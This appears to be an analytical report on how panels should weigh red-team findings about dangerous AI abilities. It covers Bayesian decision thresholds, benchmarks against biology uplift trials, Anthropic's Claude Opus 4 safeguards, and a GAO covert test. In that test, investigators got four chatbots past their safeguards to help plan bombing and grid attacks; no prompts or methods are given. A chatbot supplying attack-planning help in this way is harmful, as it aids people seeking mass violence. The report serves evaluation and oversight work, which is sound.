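| Response | Cost if the model lacks the ability | Cost of not responding if it has it | Respond above |
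| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict access to hacking functions for six weeks | $10 million | $30 million | 25% |
| Rule that the model crossed the threshold, with permanent duties | $80 million | $40 million | 67% |

With these invented costs, the thinly documented takeover (43%) justifies restrictions but not a ruling. The well-documented takeover justifies a ruling, even after the second team's failure. The one report released from ten campaigns does not justify restrictions or a ruling.

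This is the best argument for using an unreproducible success as a trigger. A panel that could only issue a ruling or do nothing would have to either ignore a 43% chance of a serious danger or impose permanent duties that would be unnecessary more than half the time.

The position also has two weaknesses. First, a temporary restriction can become permanent by default if nobody does the further tests, so an order should have an end date and name the test that would lift it. If the developer has deleted the model, the order might last until the developer supplies a closely related model for testing. Second, a rival could file a false report to cause trouble, though the panel can limit this by refusing to act on any report that lacks an attempt record.

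More testing is worth paying for when the result could change the decision. Suppose the panel is at 43% and can send in a second team:

| Second team's chance of finding a real ability | Probability if it succeeds | Probability if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 28% |
| 95% | 97% | 4% |

Either team's success would justify a ruling. But if the weaker team fails, the probability is still above 25%, so the restrictions stay. Only the stronger team's failure would lift them, which gives a developer that wants them gone a reason to pay for the stronger team.

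If the cost of inaction is very large, the formula can make the red team's findings irrelevant. With a possible loss of $8 billion, the probability needed for a ruling falls to about 1%. The panel's starting estimate of 20% is already above that, so it would have ruled before anyone tested anything. In that case the panel is really deciding whether models of this kind should need protections by default. The panel, or the legislature behind it, should set the costs before reading the report, because people who have already seen an alarming transcript may choose costs that fit it.

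### Rare successes that matter at scale

The cost of inaction depends on how many times attackers try and how often the model succeeds. Suppose that attackers would make 5,000 attempts during the six weeks, that each successful break-in does $6 million of damage, and that the restrictions, which cost $10 million as before, would prevent every break-in.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected break-ins | Expected damage | Restrict above |
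| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $3 million | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | $30 million | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | $300 million | 3% |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a second team would almost certainly fail to repeat the takeover in any reasonable number of sessions, but the restrictions could still be worth imposing. So a panel shouldn't dismiss a success as a fluke just because it is rare, and should ask how many attempts the model's users could make.

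It should also ask whether an attacker could recognise a success, as in the smoking concrete example. Someone attacking a network knows at once when they are in, so 999 failures only use computing time and risk setting off alarms. Someone with 1,000 laboratory procedures, of which one works, has to test them, which would take one person about 38 years at two weeks each. An expert who could discard most of the bad ones by reading them would need far less time, so the same success rate can be dangerous with an expert even if it is harmless with a novice.

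Good logs can show that a success happened without anyone having to repeat it. In its own test logs, Anthropic found break-ins so rare that a second team would have needed roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

How to read a sponsor's full list of campaigns also depends on how often the ability shows up. Suppose the panel starts with a 20% probability that the model is capable, assumes 2 false reports in 100, and learns that one of ten well-documented campaigns succeeded and the other nine definitely failed. If a capable model would succeed in 60% of campaigns, this record lowers the probability to about 0.2%. But if the worry is an ability that shows up in only 5% of campaigns, one success in ten is close to what the panel should expect, and the same record raises the probability to about 32%. The panel has to decide which of these abilities its threshold covers before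 it can say whether the record is reassuring.

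## Weigh the finding against benchmarks and trials

Adjudicators will usually have the developer's benchmark scores as well as the red-team finding, and in a few cases results from trials with human participants. The experts may have got a model to do something dangerous although it scores low on the benchmarks, or failed to do so although it scores high. The two kinds of test often measure different things, so adjudicators should look for an ordinary explanation of the disagreement before deciding which result to trust.

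### Expert success against low scores

The invented model solved 60 of 200 hacking puzzles, and the four attackers then reported that it took over the replica network. If the panel has the full log, it already knows whether the model or an attacker supplied the decisive step, so it can turn to the benchmark. It can most easily check whether the benchmark runs got as much effort as the red team's. The developer can rerun the 200 puzzles with the attackers' harness and token budget. If the model now solves 130, the first score was only a lower bound on its ability and no longer conflicts with the attackers' report.

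The model versions tested may also differ. As in the OpenAI report mentioned earlier, Anthropic's final Claude 4 models scored higher on a long virology task than versions without refusals.

If a rerun changes little, the panel should check what the puzzles cover. Two hundred separate puzzles may include nothing about moving from one machine to the next, which is a large part of a takeover. A model that averages 30% can also solve nearly every puzzle of one type and almost none of the others.

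If the finding is well documented, it should outweigh a low average score on whether the model can do the task, because the score doesn't contradict a network takeover that the panel has verified. The score still helps estimate how far the ability extends beyond that one network.

If the red-team test was poorly documented, the panel should first suspect that the experts contributed more than they realized, which it can't rule out without a log. A benchmark that covers the relevant skill and was run with a generous budget should then outweigh the finding until someone repeats the test with proper logging. If the benchmark runs were also weak, both results are inconclusive, and the panel shouldn't favor the low score by default.

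Brent and McKelvey used their own dialogues with three models from 2024 to challenge reassuring safety assessments. The dialogues are evidence that, for people able to judge the answers, the models could give accurate guidance on recovering a virus, but they don't show that someone who couldn't recognise a wrong answer would succeed in recovering one.

### Expert failure against high scores

Suppose instead that the model solves 190 puzzles and the attackers make no progress in two weeks. The panel should examine the red team's work before the benchmark, because the attackers may have failed because they tested a version of the model with safeguards or had too small a budget.

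If the red team was strong, the score may be misleading. On some computational biology tasks, Anthropic found that models could score very highly by searching the literature or recalling their training data, without doing the analysis. Scores also depend on how evaluators combine attempts. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, but 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic prefers the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. For a network attack, where success is obvious, the best-of-30 figure would be more relevant.

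The score may also be accurate while the benchmark leaves out something the real task requires, such as skill with laboratory equipment. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They conclude that poor performance on public benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but good performance is highly ambiguous.

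A red team's well-documented failure to elicit a dangerous capability should outweigh a high benchmark score if the team has a known hit rate and the ruling concerns attackers with similar skill and resources. A poorly documented failure should count for almost nothing. In that case, the high score means the panel can't rule out the danger, but it doesn't prove that the model crossed the threshold. Whether the score is enough to require protections depends on who has to prove what.

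### Why Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this question in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with added protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these measures, which include tighter security for the model's weights and filters meant to block help with weapons. A model reaches the company's threshold for them, called ASL-3, when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

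Anthropic lists six biology tests for this threshold, and they didn't agree:

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4 | The line Anthropic had set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial with people | 2.53 times the control group's score | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, and 5 times or more is a significant added risk |
| Red teaming by biosecurity specialists | Substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, with critical errors elsewhere | None, since the experts gave a judgement |
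| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules the ability out, and above 0.8 rules it in |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the experts' average of 22.1% | The experts' average |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Beat experts on 17, against 18 for an earlier model | 27 |
| Four sets from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | At or above human level on three | Human level on all four |

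The red team's warning and the flat score on the 33 questions are an example of experts succeeding while scores are low. Anthropic gave the questions little weight because it considered the human grading unreliable. It also noted that the virology test couldn't separate the two models because the earlier one had already passed the expert average.

The planning trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Deloitte staff graded the plans against a rubric. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with the model averaged 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. Every participant made critical errors.

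Anthropic doesn't state what the margins represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If they are standard errors, it runs from below 1 to above 7. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial couldn't establish whether the true ratio was above or below it. Anthropic concluded that 2.53 was close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the ability.

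Ho and Berg point out that the upper line, five times the control score of 25%, is 125%, and that Anthropic doesn't give the range of possible scores. Anthropic's alternative line, a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required a score of 105%. If scores stop at 100%, no result from this trial could have reached either line.

That would be a serious fault if Anthropic had needed to prove that the model crossed the threshold, but its policy also requires the stronger protections when it hasn't shown that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if later tests put the model below the threshold. Co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

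Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified, although they also think the industry's evaluations don't provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Both views can be right, because weak evidence of danger can be enough to reject a claim of safety. A panel that cites Opus 4 as a precedent should cite it for that principle. If the rule had required proof that the model crossed the threshold, the same evidence would probably not have been enough.

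### What a laboratory trial measured

A written plan is several steps short of a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that planning trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic protocols with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude, but all the participants did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to improve their results.

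The much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had the opposite problem. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

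The researchers registered the main outcome, completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus), in advance. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

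The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their forecasts of 12% and 27% were also far too high. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

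Other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without (p = 0.059). More people with models than without reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 tracked. An analysis pooling the trial's five tasks estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), but the researchers designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

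The trial's upper end of 2.62 is below Anthropic's line of 2.8, but this does not clear Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic's ratio compares grades for written plans, while the trial's compares the share of people who completed physical work. Opus 4 was also only one of several models that participants could choose. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which Anthropic's threat model includes.

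Some of the models that participants used had beaten specialists on benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers published by METR (2026). The trial shows that a model can score highly even when few of the people using it succeed, though the participants were novices, so it isn't an example of expert failure. One explanation is that novices using a model can do worse than the model alone, as Zhang found. On the Virology Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

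The trial should take precedence over benchmarks on whether mid-2025 models greatly increased the number of novices who finished the sequence, because it measured exactly that and did so carefully. It can't support the conclusion that the models gave no help. The researchers also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because later models and better-trained users might do more.

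### Newer trials and a second look at the notebooks

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial's DNA assembly task that shows how much the interpretation of the results depends on the attempt record. In the original coding, 56 people in the group with models had requested the correct materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill had stopped most of them.

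Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). They attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from the models and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's main result, but it makes that result a worse guide to current models.

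The newest trial is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November. Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Specialists drew up a 14-item scoring rubric, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors", while citing the small sample and a significant outlier. Both make the result uncertain, and neither is evidence that the uplift is small. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

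The main trials measured different outcomes, and their ratios aren't on a common scale:

| Trial | What people had to produce | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A written plan, in up to two days | Claude Opus 4 and internet against internet only | 2.53 times the score, no interval given |
| Zhang, February 2026 | Answers to computer-based biology tasks, in up to 13 hours | Several models against internet only | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
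| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026 | Three physical laboratory results, in eight weeks | Several models and internet against internet only | 0.79 times the completion rate (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Reflection, November 2026 | A written protocol | Beam against Kimi K3 | Inconclusive, on a small sample |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests, based on the two trials from February, that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A panel should therefore match the trial to its threshold. The two planning trials are most relevant to a threshold for help with planning, and the laboratory trial is most relevant to one for help with producing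 an agent.

### Rating one finding with GRADE-CERQual

Unlike a trial result, a red-team finding written in prose has no confidence interval or p-value, so a panel may be tempted to ignore it or trust it on instinct. Health researchers face the same problem when they combine interview studies, for instance to learn why patients stop taking a medicine. They use GRADE-CERQual (Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research), which builds on GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence.

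Reviewers start by assuming high confidence in a finding and lower it for problems with any of four components:

- *Methodological limitations* are faults in how researchers designed or carried out the studies.
- *Coherence* is how well the finding fits the data behind it.
- *Adequacy* is whether there are enough data, in enough detail.
- *Relevance* is how closely the studies' setting matches the question that the reviewers are asking.

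The reviewers grade their concern about each of the four components, then rate their overall confidence as high, moderate, low or very low and write down their reasons. No formula combines the four grades, so two panels could reach different ratings, but each would have to show which concerns lowered its confidence.

This example applies the method to Deloitte's red-team finding that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon. The ratings below are for the published account.

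| Component | Concern | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methodological limitations | Serious | The testing lasted three days. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers or attempts, or what the same people could have found without the model. |
| Coherence | Moderate | Readers can't compare the conclusion with any actual exchange. The testers also saw errors that would have stopped many attackers. |
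| Adequacy | Serious | The evidence is one exercise by one team, in a few sentences. |
| Relevance | Moderate | The testers had a version without safeguards, which fits the question. But they were biosecurity specialists, and the threshold concerns people with basic training. |

The overall rating would be low, which in this method means the finding is possibly right. A panel that could read the logs and the detailed report the testers wrote for Anthropic might have only minor concerns about method and coherence, and might rate the finding higher. Concerns about adequacy would still limit the rating until another team had done similar work.

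The method's designers meant it for findings drawn from several studies, so applying it to one report goes beyond its purpose. It also starts from high confidence, which is generous for a report that a sponsor chose to release. Its four components don't cover withheld results, although its developers have discussed adding a component for them, so the panel still needs the sponsor's full list of campaigns. The rating also doesn't replace the false-report rate that the panel needs for its probability.

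### Two results from one team

The panel may also overcount results that share a source. Suppose the attackers report a takeover and, a week later, a second one on a different replica network. A reported takeover had a likelihood ratio of 6 in the first Bayesian calculation. If the two reports were independent, their combined ratio would be 36, and the panel's probability would rise from 20% to 90%.

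But an attacker who unknowingly did the decisive step the first time will probably do it again. Suppose a team that has made one false report makes another 70% of the time, and a team with a genuine success repeats it 80% of the time. The second report then has a ratio of only 80 to 70, so it raises the probability from 60% to 63%.

Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 has this problem. Deloitte did the red teaming, graded the planning trial, wrote the 33 questions and helped to develop the long virology tasks. SecureBio also worked on those tasks and made the Virology Capabilities Test. Only LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, had no input from either. If Deloitte's specialists tend to overrate written knowledge compared with laboratory skill, the planning trial and the red teaming could both overstate the danger.

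The same caution applies to commentary. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection against misuse. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, so the two articles shouldn't count as two separate expert opinions. The notebook counts are still good evidence, because others with the notebooks could check them.

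For any pair of results, the panel can ask what single mistake would make both wrong. If it can think of a plausible one, it should treat the pair as little more than one result.

### What each state of documentation permits

The table is this report's own synthesis of the checks described so far, and no regulator or treaty body has adopted it. "Further testing" can include temporary restrictions while the tests run. "Corroboration" means support for a conclusion that also rests on another team's evidence.

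| State of documentation | Prompt for further testing | Corroboration | Sole basis for a ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Reported success:** a summary only, without the model version, effort or number of attempts | Yes | No | No |
| **Reported success:** version, safeguards, effort, testers' skills and counts given, but no log | Yes | Yes, with limited weight | No |
| **Reported success:** a full attempt record that the panel or a trusted body has examined, with the model's own contribution clear, but no repetition | Yes | Yes | Only for a claim that the model can do the task, and only if the panel has rerun the output itself or knows that the team rarely makes false reports |
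| **Reported success:** the same record, and an independent team has succeeded in a fresh attempt | Yes, to measure how often it happens | Yes | Yes, for the claim that both teams tested |
| **Reported failure:** no details of access, budget or skill | Yes, if benchmark scores are high | No | No |
| **Reported failure:** a full record, an unguarded version, a known hit rate and a budget at which results had stopped improving | Yes, when the model or its tools change | Yes | Only for a ruling that attackers with similar skill and resources are unlikely to succeed |

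## Apply the checks to a real report: the US watchdog's covert tests of four chatbots

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, released a 61-page report on a red-team exercise against ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators tested the consumer products without telling the companies. GAO published an outline of the exercise but withheld the most sensitive parts. Adjudicators may often have to work from similarly incomplete material.

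The investigators posed as attackers in two scenarios, one aiming to kill many people with an explosive device and the other to damage the economy by attacking the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they assigned two platforms to each scenario at random. They ran one test per platform. Safeguards intervened on all four, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They checked the results with outside experts and site visits, and GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable.

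### Where the news accounts differ

GAO published the report, *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November, which is why both dates appear in the press.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) relays GAO's summary, which dates the tests to spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* gives May, which is consistent. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the two grid plans used the same method, but GAO's summary describes two different methods.

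The number of prompts matters more. FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, so FedScoop's figure probably covers ChatGPT alone. A reader who took it for the total across all four platforms would underestimate how much testing the investigators did.

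GAO's wording also varies in strength. The summary, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, refers to "verified, feasible attacks". The report concludes more cautiously that the plans were largely viable and that an actual attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information supplied. A panel should use the cautious version because it fits what the investigators could check.

### The claim

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. IBTimes UK reports that GAO assessed whether the chatbots' information could help someone plan an attack, but not whether the attack would succeed. In OpenAI's classification, GAO's finding is mainly a claim about safeguards, because the products gave help they should have withheld.

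"Could help someone plan" is a loose success rule, since a calendar of public events would satisfy it. GAO's results went further than that, but a panel would still want a rule, written before the first test, that states what kind of information counts and how specific it has to be.

GAO also claimed that AI sped up planning, which needs different evidence. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO as saying that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI.

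### The versions and accounts tested

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names are too broad to identify a specific system. "Claude 4" could mean anything from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in Saban's June paper. The exact version and date would help an attacker little, so GAO has no obvious reason to leave them out.

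SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that its moderation varies by account type and that the paid US accounts GAO used are lower-risk than free or foreign ones. The Grok result may therefore not apply to free accounts, though an attacker can also pay for a subscription.

An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Google likewise said that the tests involved earlier models. Current products may therefore not have the same weaknesses, but this doesn't change what happened in the spring. Hassan responds in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026) that the older models "are still out there". A panel can check this by asking each company which tested versions customers can still use, and with which safeguards.

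### The testers

Hassan told NHPR that there were four undercover investigators. GAO has good reason not to name them, since they may do covert work again, but it could describe their skills without identifying them. A panel would need to know how much experience they had with AI models, explosives and power systems, and whether each platform had its own investigator.

The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, but that describes their accounts, and they may have been far more skilled than most users. GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. NHPR's summary that users can "easily" bypass the safeguards goes beyond what tests by four professional investigators can show.

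The covert design has two advantages over most of the tests described so far. The companies didn't choose the testers, set the deadline or prepare the product. The models also had fewer clues that they were being tested, because the investigators used the same service as the public.

### The attempt record

GAO withheld its investigators' prompts and methods, and which platform produced each result, because disclosure could help others repeat the experiments. That is a strong reason to withhold the prompts, especially if people can still use the older models. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work.

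That reason doesn't apply to counts, because GAO could publish the number of conversations, messages and refusals for each platform without helping an attacker. A partial count exists for one platform. In a GAO video interview cited by FedScoop, Walsh said that representatives of the company that discussed the 300 prompts had described about a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. By that account, almost none of the results were harmful. If the company was OpenAI, this fits its statement that three responses fell short of its policies.

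Three responses out of 325 is about 0.9%, and one successful test out of one is 100%, but neither figure is the rate at which ChatGPT's safeguards fail. The investigators presumably adapted later requests to earlier answers, so the 325 responses aren't independent trials. By Kaur's rule, the whole test counts as one trial.

The record may also have gaps. IBTimes UK reports that two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and that the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A panel should ask whether the investigators saved their own copies during the tests and, if so, compare them with the companies' server records.

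In an earlier report on security testing at federal agencies, GAO itself criticised some of them for not sufficiently documenting their test methods and results.

### The effort

Each test succeeded in less than 12 hours, so the four together took less than 48 hours. If investigators worked one at a time, stopped each test when it succeeded, and had the same chance of success in every hour and on every platform, then four successes in 48 hours are compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of up to 44 hours per success. Even at that upper limit, the safeguards would delay such a team by only about a working week.

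If all four investigators worked on each test together, the person-hours would be up to four times as high. The figure may also leave out preparation. CBS News reports that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and the investigators may have spent some of that time learning how to approach the models before the tests. A panel should ask for preparation hours separately.

### Whether the plans would work

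Expert opinion supports the finding. Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had looked at the instructions for a device and confirmed it would detonate. In the GAO video that FedScoop cites, he said experts had also confirmed that the grid attacks would have an effect. Investigators visited sites and found errors, including misplaced roads on a map and physical barriers missing from a plan.

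Cybernews reports that Walsh called the two explosive-device plans "free of hallucinations". That is hard to reconcile with IBTimes UK's report that one proposed attack date didn't coincide with a scheduled event. Only those two plans gave exact dates, according to GAO's summary and FedScoop's account, so the error was probably in one of them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions. A panel should ask for the full list of errors and how serious the experts thought each one was.

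The experts' judgement is useful, but it isn't a physical test. GAO modified some verification steps for safety and didn't test every instruction, which was the responsible choice. It could still have strengthened the expert review by mixing in other plans with known faults. Walsh's accounts describe showing experts the output but don't mention this step.

The exercise differs from GAO's older covert tests in this respect. *Investigative Operations*, GAO testimony from 2007, describes investigators who used counterfeit documents to cross the US border with radioactive material, and calls such operations "irrefutable evidence" about how agencies deal with threats. Once the investigators were across, nobody needed an expert to establish that the controls had failed. A written plan is weaker evidence of danger because other people have to judge whether it would work.

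### Who supplied the details

According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO's conclusion still refers to "the plans generated by AI". OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's analysis. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that its purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI.

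OpenAI's objection is sound for any claim about what the models can do. If an investigator corrected a faulty step, the finished plan could have been better than anything the model wrote, and experts who reviewed only that plan would have overrated the model.

The objection weakens the claim about safeguards much less, because a single response that the product should have withheld is enough to support that claim. OpenAI identified three in its own review. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, so its finding is the best evidence in the public accounts that a named product's safeguards failed.

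### Whether ordinary research would have done as well

GAO wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many of them were available on the internet. A safeguard can still fail when the chatbot reveals nothing secret. OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate elsewhere.

The lack of a baseline without a model, which Anthropic pointed out, is a serious problem for judging uplift, though. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK. Its statement about weeks or months is therefore an estimate by experienced investigators, not a measurement. So is its suggestion that the platforms could raise ideas that basic research wouldn't readily find.

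The estimate may well be right, and a small trial could test it. GAO could give eight investigators the same planning task and randomly assign four to use a chatbot and the internet, and the other four to use only the internet. If the chatbot made no difference, all four people using it would finish before any of the others in only about one of 70 such trials. If the real difference is between hours and weeks, eight people would probably be enough to show it. Graders who didn't know which group wrote each plan would also have to confirm that the faster plans were as good. RAND's expert exercise had an internet-only group, but it compared the quality of the plans and didn't measure speed.

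### Replication and the companies' replies

Nobody has independently repeated GAO's tests. OpenAI replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, Astra also refused the prompts behind the three responses that had fallen short.

This is useful evidence that the recorded requests no longer work, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and GAO didn't verify it. The replay also doesn't show how Astra would fare against an investigator who tried something else after a refusal. A better check would give a new team Astra, the same success rule and the same 12 hours.

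Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system, but it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic's letter asking for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". The request is reasonable, and GAO has a precedent for meeting it. The 2007 testimony describes a "corrective action briefing" after each covert operation, in which investigators share the results with the organisation they tested and suggest remedies if necessary.

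Anthropic also told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. The tests give some evidence on layered safeguards. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended, which was too late to keep the information from the investigator. The suspension might still have stopped later misuse of the account.

### Which claims the report supports

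The report supports the claim that safeguards failed at least once on each of the four products in spring 2026. The evidence is strongest for ChatGPT, because OpenAI confirmed part of it. For the other three, the evidence rests on GAO's account, which no company denies in the replies quoted in the press. This is enough for most purposes, including deciding to order more tests, but a regulator who wanted to penalise a particular company would need the logs.

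The report doesn't support a failure rate for any product. One success by the investigators in one test is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Pooling the four tests narrows the range to between 40% and 100%, but that range describes how often these investigators would succeed against popular chatbots in general and ignores differences between products and scenarios. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms.

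The report also doesn't show uplift over other sources, because the tests had no control group. It doesn't show that any model crossed a capability threshold either, which GAO didn't set out to test. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, for example, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so plans for an ordinary explosive device or an attack on the grid fall outside it. A threshold for help with conventional attacks would cover the scenarios, but the panel would still have to establish what the models contributed.

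### What a confidential annex could add

GAO could resolve several of these doubts without new tests by giving a confidential annex to the committee or to a government body with the expertise to read it.

| Contents of the annex | What a reader could settle |
| --- | --- |
| The key linking each anonymous result to a platform, with the exact model version, account type and dates | Which product failed, and whether customers can still use that version |
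| Complete conversations, with times | How many requests each success took, and when each safeguard intervened |
| Each important detail in the plans, marked with its source: model, investigator or outside research | How much the models contributed |
| Hours per investigator, with preparation listed separately | What the method would cost a likely attacker |
| The experts' questions, answers and disagreements, and a list of untested steps | How well "largely viable" describes each plan |

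Each company could receive only the conversations with its own product, so it could fix the weakness without learning about its competitors'. The source of each detail is probably the most valuable item in the annex, because it addresses OpenAI's objection and nobody outside GAO can reconstruct it. The annex still couldn't supply a failure rate or a measure of uplift, which would take more tests and a control group.

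### The Senate's response

GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private companies' products, not a federal agency. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs from January 2027, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI safety. She told NHPR that she wants a law to stop companies from releasing a new model until it is clear that their safeguards would prevent this kind of misuse. She also wants companies to report to law enforcement anyone who attempts it.

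GAO tested safeguards, so its evidence suits a rule about safeguards much better than a capability threshold. But Congress would have to decide how much resistance is enough. Suppose the law required that testers as skilled as GAO's need an average of at least 500 hours per success. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 hours of testing without a success, or roughly nine weeks for four full-time testers. Each of the four products GAO tested would have failed within the first 12 hours.
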